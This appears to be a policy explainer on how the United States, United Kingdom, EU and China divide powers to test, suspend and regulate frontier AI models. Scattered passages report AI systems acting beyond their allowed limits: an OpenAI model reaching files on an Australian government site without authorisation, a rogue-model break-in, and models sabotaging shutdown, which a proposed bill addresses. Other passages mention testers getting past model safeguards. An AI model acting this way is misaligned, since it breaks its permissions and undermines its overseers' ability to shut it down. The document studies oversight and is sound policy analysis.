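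A regulator could order the developer to suspend the model. In January 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing aircraft a day after a panel blew out of one in flight. The agency was slower in March 2019, when it took three days to ground another type of Boeing aircraft after a second fatal crash, and many other countries acted first. An AI regulator could have a similar power. It could suspend a model for a few days, give its reasons in writing and ask a judge for more time. Unlike an export control, such an order could cover Americans as well as foreigners.

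A new regulator would be of no use until it opened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a response to the 2008 financial crisis, opened a year after Congress passed the law creating it. A new regulator might also be less independent than its designers hoped, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president can dismiss the bureau's director at will.

The Atomic Energy Commission did much more than regulate. Congress created it in 1946, and the following January it took over the factories and laboratories of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. Led by five civilian commissioners, it ran the production of American nuclear weapons, owned the country's fissile material and, from 1954, licensed private reactors. An AI commission with comparable control could switch off a faulty model without negotiating with anyone.

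The Atomic Energy Commission began with a programme that the government already owned. Private companies built today's frontier models, so to create a similar commission for AI, Congress would have to buy them out or take control of their work, and probably pay compensation. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to judge its own projects. In the 1950s it reassured families living downwind of its Nevada bomb tests about fallout that later proved harmful. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An AI commission that had trained or approved a model would have a similar reason to play down a jailbreak.

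The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961, had a much narrower job. It advised the president, studied how to verify agreements and took part in nuclear weapons negotiations until the State Department absorbed it in 1999. An AI version would be little help in an emergency involving an American model. But if the dangerous model were Chinese and already publicly downloadable, none of the other bodies could recall it, and the US government would need people who knew their Chinese counterparts and could judge their answers. Bessent currently leads the dialogue with China alongside his work at the Treasury.

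In an emergency like the one in June, naming a lead agency would help soonest. The president could do it with another memorandum, and CAISI already has testers, though it would need many more. But the lead agency would still have to ask for the developer's cooperation or rely on an export law that may not apply. Only Congress can give an agency clear power to suspend a model, or stop the next president from revoking the arrangement.

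## Why is so little of this written into statute?

Congress has never passed a law that regulates the safety of frontier models. Presidents have instead used executive orders, which they can issue and cancel quickly.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks on AI. Developers of the largest models had to report their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as gene sequences, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

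In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made developers report every quarter. It was still a draft when Trump revoked the order, then less than 15 months old, a few hours after taking office on 20 January 2025.

The testing institute, now CAISI, survived because the Commerce Department had set it up under existing powers. But the government lost its only legal right to be told about new models in advance. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, no federal rule had required the company to warn officials.

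### Proposals for federal oversight

Members of both parties have proposed laws that would last longer. None had passed either house by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main backers | Who would get the power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Energy Department | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
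| Great American AI Act | Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) | CAISI | Draft of June 2026; its ideas on frontier models went into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | A new under secretary at Commerce | Sent to two House committees in July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Homeland Security, through CISA | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 |
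| Senate "duty of care" proposal | Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Commerce secretary | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | A new federal agency | Introduced in both houses in September 2026 |

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would have 90 days to start a compulsory testing programme. Companies that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The two senators pressed their leaders for a vote in September 2026, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

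The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger companies, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on it by its release and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents, such as stolen weights or a loss of control. A company with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in such spending would have to hire a government-licensed verifier, which could inspect its unredacted records at any time.

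The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary would need new findings to renew a final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

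If this had been the law in June, Anthropic would normally have received notice and a chance to fix Fable 5, instead of 90 minutes to shut out foreigners. These orders would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, though Commerce might still argue that an export control served some other purpose.

The bill's threshold is too high to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. The new under secretary could raise it, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects that developers would still decide whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweighed the danger.

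Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act and while the Hugging Face break-in was in the news that week. It is a federal bill, although Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) lists it with state bills. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to keep the technical means to slow, restrict or shut down their models. Homeland Security could order them to do so if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Officials would have to choose a measure proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out.

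The bill covers only systems that a company already offers to outside users and that bring in at least $500 million a year. The Hugging Face break-in helped inspire the bill, but one of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so the bill might not have covered it. A developer also could not switch off copies of an open-weight model running on other people's machines.

In July 2024, a Senate committee approved a bill to give CAISI a legal basis, but the bill expired with that Congress. The June 2026 draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and let it pay experts more than normal civil-service rates, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The FRONTIER Act gives the oversight powers to the new under secretary rather than to CAISI.

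Mandatory incident reporting has the widest support. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. According to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*, the Kill Switch Act also requires reports. So does a plan that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published in October.

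### Disagreement inside the administration

Republicans in Congress have had trouble telling what the president would sign. An early version of Executive Order 14409 gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model. Trump called off the signing in May because he feared the order would hold back American companies, then signed it in June with the limit cut to 30 days. David Sacks, who had resisted the earlier version, said the shorter period would let laboratories comply without delaying releases.

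Officials who agreed on the need for action disagreed over who should take it. After the Fable episode, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while allies of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

On 14 September Trump said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign a new law. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, cites this as one reason the Senate's duty of care proposal faced long odds. Under that proposal, the commerce secretary could require developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. Trump also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", but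 two weeks later he signed the accord in which six companies promised to control frontier models.

The administration does want one kind of AI statute. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state laws.

### The dispute over state laws

While Congress debated, states passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, protects employees who report dangers, and generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

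Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject by passing its own. The first big attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders then tried to put an override in the annual defence act, but dropped it that December.

Trump turned to Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center points out in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a state may change its law to avoid a fight. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any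 court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

The White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is also a Republican. He beat a sitting state senator in a primary four months later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

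A federal AI law is hard to pass because overriding state laws would gain it some votes but lose it others. Industry groups want a single national rulebook in return for accepting new federal duties. Many state lawmakers and safety groups fear that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones.

Trahan and Obernolte have tried three versions of a federal override of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the June version, which would have overridden, for three years, any state law aimed specifically at developing AI models. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing it. The July bill would override state laws only on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, but with no end date. In November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state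 laws in place. Lau and colleagues noted that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies and may drive some services out of a state. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that overriding state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

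Most of those state laws concern other uses of AI, such as deepfakes or hiring. Only a few state laws cover frontier models so far, and they are similar. A developer that reported every serious incident within 72 hours would meet New York's deadline and, except in emergencies, California's. The case for one rulebook will get stronger if more states write their own versions.

### Committees, money and China

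The main bills would empower three different departments, which answer to different committees. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would empower the Energy Department, but it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, has been negotiating the duty of care proposal, which would give the power to Commerce. Cruz may prefer that approach on its merits, but committee chairs also generally have reason to favour agencies they oversee.

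A special committee on AI could bring this work together. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed one for the Senate, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wants a joint one with the House, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Some Democrats who will lead existing committees in January are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

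AI companies and investors have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour a single national framework. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Meta also spent about $26 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

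These sums date from before the main election campaign, so the final totals will be higher. Opponents of state regulation had far more money, but the sums don't show that money stopped any particular bill. The industry lost the Senate vote on the freeze by 99 to 1, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in the House. Some opponents of the companies' proposals also want stricter rules. Hawley, for instance, wants developers to pay for damage caused by agents they designed recklessly, and answered the industry's request for an antitrust exemption with "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

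Opponents of legislation are more open about their fear of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, thinks Congress can guard against the most serious threats without giving up the American lead.

How much a law would help China depends on what it required. The Institute for Progress thinks American models lead Chinese ones by six and a half months. A 30-day wait before release is less than a sixth of that, and the developer could keep working on its next model during the wait. A requirement to report incidents need not delay releases at all. Concern about helping China is a much stronger objection to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a new agency.

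### The case for waiting

Some people object in principle to passing a federal law now. If existing laws are enough, as Trump and Emil Michael say, a new statute would add costs without much extra protection. It is hard to judge whether they are right until Michael publishes the promised list of those laws.

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia also says that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", so even a temporary federal override could stop states from responding to new dangers. But Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so this argument supports a narrow federal law more than no federal law.

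Another reason to wait is that Congress might write a poor technical guess into law and never correct it. A 1986 statute still gives emails stored for more than 180 days less protection than newer ones, because storage was once so expensive that old messages looked abandoned. The threshold of 10^26 operations, which California and the FRONTIER Act adopted from Biden's order, may also be turning into an outdated rule that stays in law.

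Congress could reduce this danger by letting an agency raise or lower the threshold, or by giving the law an expiry date. Waiting to legislate also hasn't kept the government out of the industry. Axios calls the administration's mix of export controls, voluntary tests and purchasing rules a "shadow AI policy".

### What voters want

AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

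These polls measure worry, so legislators can't tell from them whether to support audits, a kill switch or a ban. A voter can think AI is moving too fast and still care more about prices or health care. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills and land. Congress has already responded to that concern with the power-cost rules in the December permitting law.

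Timing mattered too. Solender observes that the parties now cooperate mostly after crises, as they did on infrastructure and chip factories after the pandemic. Public alarm about AI rose sharply in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Several members of Congress revived their bills, but the House was about to start a six-week recess that ran past the election. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act that month and add rules on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

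### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses on 3 November 2026. From January they will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will then be able to choose committee chairs, hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help. To pass most bills, they will need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans must join them. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

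Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January and can revise them then. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). It would suit a Democratic House better than the July bill, but without Obernolte it may be less likely to win the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

The elections may also lead states to put more pressure on the industry. Democrats gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass laws like RAISE, AI companies may accept stricter federal duties in return for a single set of national rules.

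The annual defence act offers another route, since members are reluctant to vote against military pay. The act for 2026 set up the Pentagon's committee on artificial general intelligence and wrote limits on investment in Chinese AI into statute, but left out the override of state laws. Leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the act for 2027, none of which is among the main frontier-oversight bills.

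A president can veto the defence act, but doing so is politically damaging. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode the veto nine days later. Supporters of frontier oversight could try to add it to the defence act next year, but they would first have to settle whether federal law should override state laws, a question that has divided Trahan and Obernolte.

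## How do the United Kingdom, the European Union and China divide the same work?

The United Kingdom has the best-funded government testers of frontier models, but no law requiring developers to work with them. The European Union has such a law, but leaves national security to its member states. In China, companies must register most public chatbots with the state, which checks mainly whether the chatbots' answers are politically and socially acceptable.

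### British testing by agreement

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, an annual budget of £66 million, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised it another £120 million, nearly two years' budget, for testing and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

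AISI studies cyberattacks, safeguards and whether a model can do its own AI research, copy itself or evade human control. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It released its findings six days later, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported.

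Developers give AISI this access voluntarily. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, reports of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Such a disagreement may have arisen in June. A member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed only that AISI had tested both, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

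Other British bodies do have legal powers, but only over particular uses of AI. Under the policy described in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The medicines regulator can act against an unsafe diagnostic tool, for example, but no regulator is responsible for the general-purpose model behind it.

The business department controls exports through its Export Control Joint Unit. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* explains that since July 2026 the department has also housed the Investment Security Unit, which administers the National Security and Investment Act. AI is one of 17 sectors in which the Act requires buyers to notify the government before they take a large stake in a company, and ministers can block the deal. Ministers therefore have more power over the sale of a small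 British AI company than over the release of an American frontier model in Britain.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office in July and created an AI Taskforce in his own office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. On 30 November he added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Coordination in Britain now depends on the prime minister's attention, much as it depends on the president's in the United States.

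### Do American testers see models first?

Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before launching it on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

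Later that month Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had told Bloomberg that the request had been made. If this was already the policy, it had not stopped AISI from testing the first Mythos or GPT-6 Astra before release, though American officials may have finished testing them first.

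On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described this as the end of a rule requiring White House approval first. Narayan credited talks between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles.

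The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the announcement did not name every model. The announcement also left open whether American testers still go first, since AISI could receive a model after the NSA but before its public release. Narayan said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

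### A compact before a law

The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
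3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI will publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Narayan has also said the United Kingdom will work with India on standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

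Burnham bases the urgency on a letter from AISI, which said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI "remain[s] highly uncertain" but believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects" a global scheme of control, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων»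 για το AI*, a summary of a Politico analysis on the Greek site enikos.gr, reports that few people know what form the compact will take, though some of those involved picture a "coalition of the willing".

The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Most members backed a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025, although the United States stayed away and Argentina would not endorse the text. They could do something similar in Manchester, but a compact without the United States would have little influence over the companies that build most frontier models.

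Burnham told a parliamentary committee that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government has set no timetable for such a bill. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI law. The business committee went further in November, recommending a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

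There is a reasonable case for waiting, because most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction and would prefer to follow one set of rules. But the summit is almost a year away, and Burnham himself says governments may need safeguards sooner. A domestic law could start with duties that need no foreign agreement, such as reporting incidents that affect people in Britain.

### European powers over models

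The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, exercised through the Commission's AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model poses if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, so the EU rules probably cover many of the Claude models that fall below that threshold.

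A developer can estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying six by the number of weights the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although V3 was the basis for the reasoning model that surprised American officials a month later. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

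Suppose an American company plans a model for the European market that will take 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which may be well before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply and asks developers to send the AI Office a safety report by the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

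These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Now the AI Office can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $47 billion, Anthropic's annual rate in May, could be fined up to about $1.4 billion.

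The best-known delays to the Act concern its rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules, and in May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to apply them from December 2027 for most uses and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

The EU rules also cover open-weight models with systemic risk, whereas the American testing framework does not cover open models. But the Commission cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and it would have difficulty collecting a fine from a Chinese developer with no European business.

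The AI Office also has little to do with intelligence or defence. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, because governments did not want to share control of their intelligence services and armed forces. The AI Act therefore excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office can ask how well a commercial model hacks, but it cannot order French or German intelligence agencies to say which attacks they fear most. France has its own testing institute, under the office that coordinates national defence and security.

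The EU and its member states divide responsibility for export controls in a similar way. The EU has a common list of controlled goods, but national governments issue the licences. The Dutch government, for example, decides whether ASML may ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. National governments also decide whether to block a foreign investment, although the Commission can give an opinion. A board of member states' representatives helps the Commission apply the AI Act consistently, but it has no authority over these security decisions.

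### Chinese registration and Party control

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

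In China, a standards committee known as TC260 tells companies how to test their models. Its 2024 requirements call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those drawn from a list it should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from making chatbots that refuse every question that touches on politics.

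Passing these tests is weak evidence that a model would not help a determined attacker. DeepSeek's models did badly when CAISI tried common ways of getting round their safeguards, though a registered service may add filters that the model itself lacks. The Interim Measures also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the Chinese public, so they would not stop a laboratory from using an unregistered model to automate its own research.

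The CAC can summon executives, order corrections and have a service suspended. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, four days after the company listed its shares in New York. Few American or European regulators could act so quickly against a large company, and a Chinese company has little hope of defeating such an order in court.

China's Ministry of Commerce runs export controls, together with the science ministry when the export is a technology. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the two ministries added algorithms for personalised recommendations to the list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any deal. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, leads security reviews of foreign investment with the Ministry of Commerce.

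In China, the Communist Party coordinates the work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, so the same officials serve a Party commission and regulate companies. A separate Party commission directs science and technology, and several ministries promote the AI industry. Xi can settle disputes among these bodies more easily than an American president can settle a dispute with Congress. But when ministries disagree below his level, outsiders usually learn of it only from the final text.

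China's published safety commitments are broader than its registration tests. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is advisory and sets no penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to set up safety teams and test their models through an industry alliance. Like the American accord, these promises have no published enforcement mechanism. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, says the state will strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, but does not require developers to test for loss of control.

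### Rival forums

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Li said a few countries and companies might otherwise monopolise AI, and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries. That offer may appeal to governments that cannot buy the best American chips and do not belong to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition. Accepting it could make them dependent on Chinese suppliers and give Beijing a leading role in setting standards.

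A month later the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member. It scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments compare policies, but neither can inspect a developer. In February 2026 the assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel, with the United States and Paraguay against.

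The United Kingdom chairs a more technical group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, the EU and France, according to the UK Parliament. China was not one of the ten founders. Members can develop common tests without agreeing on common laws, which may be why the United States belongs to the network while rejecting global regulation.

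Finland and Norway have led a call for mandatory testing before release. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that more than 20 countries support it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but that the United States, China and the United Kingdom do not. Darren Jones, a former British minister, suggested that the United Kingdom was staying close to Washington partly to protect AISI's access to American models. If so, relying on voluntary access limits the United Kingdom's freedom to take a different position from the United States.

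### What can a country without frontier developers do?

The United Kingdom is almost such a country itself, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. AISI shows that a government can get early access to models by offering developers skilled testing. The Star reports that countries including Australia, Canada, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes. A smaller country could specialise, for instance in testing how models handle its own language, and share its results with the others. It can also download and test an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

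A country can also pass a law, but a law that covers only its own market has limited reach. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British or European duty to submit models sold in those markets might not have applied to it. If the US government also forbade Anthropic to share a model, a British law could keep the model out of Britain but could not give AISI access to it. Legal power would have been more useful in June, when Fable 5 was about to go on public sale, because a regulator could have delayed its British release over AISI's findings.

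The EU can demand more because few developers would give up a market of about 450 million people. A small country probably could not demand as much, but it could ask developers for the safety reports they already prepare for the AI Office, which would take them very little extra work.

Compulsion may also make developers less open. AISI says its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models, but a company that fears punishment might hand over only what the law requires. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the Commons committee would keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies, which might preserve some of this openness. The regulator would still need AISI's findings to enforce anything, though, so companies would want to know which findings AISI passed on.

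Countries can also protect themselves from models they have no power over. Business Standard reported that an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website. In November, an attack that Burnham said had used AI tools forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. According to 10 Downing Street, a bill now before Parliament would require essential services and data centres to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and the government has promised to review whether the rules should cover its own services too.

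| Task | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | AISI, by agreement with developers | AI Office, with legal powers; some national institutes | Companies, under the CAC's registration rules |
| Compel a developer | No body for frontier models; existing regulators for particular uses | European Commission, through the AI Office | CAC, with the police and industry ministries |
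| Control exports | Business department | Member states, using a common EU list | Ministry of Commerce, with the science ministry for technology |
| Screen investment | Business department | Member states; the Commission gives opinions | National Development and Reform Commission, with the Ministry of Commerce |
| Coordinate | Cabinet committee under the prime minister; AI Taskforce | Commission and a board of member states; national governments on security | Party commissions, including one that Xi chairs |
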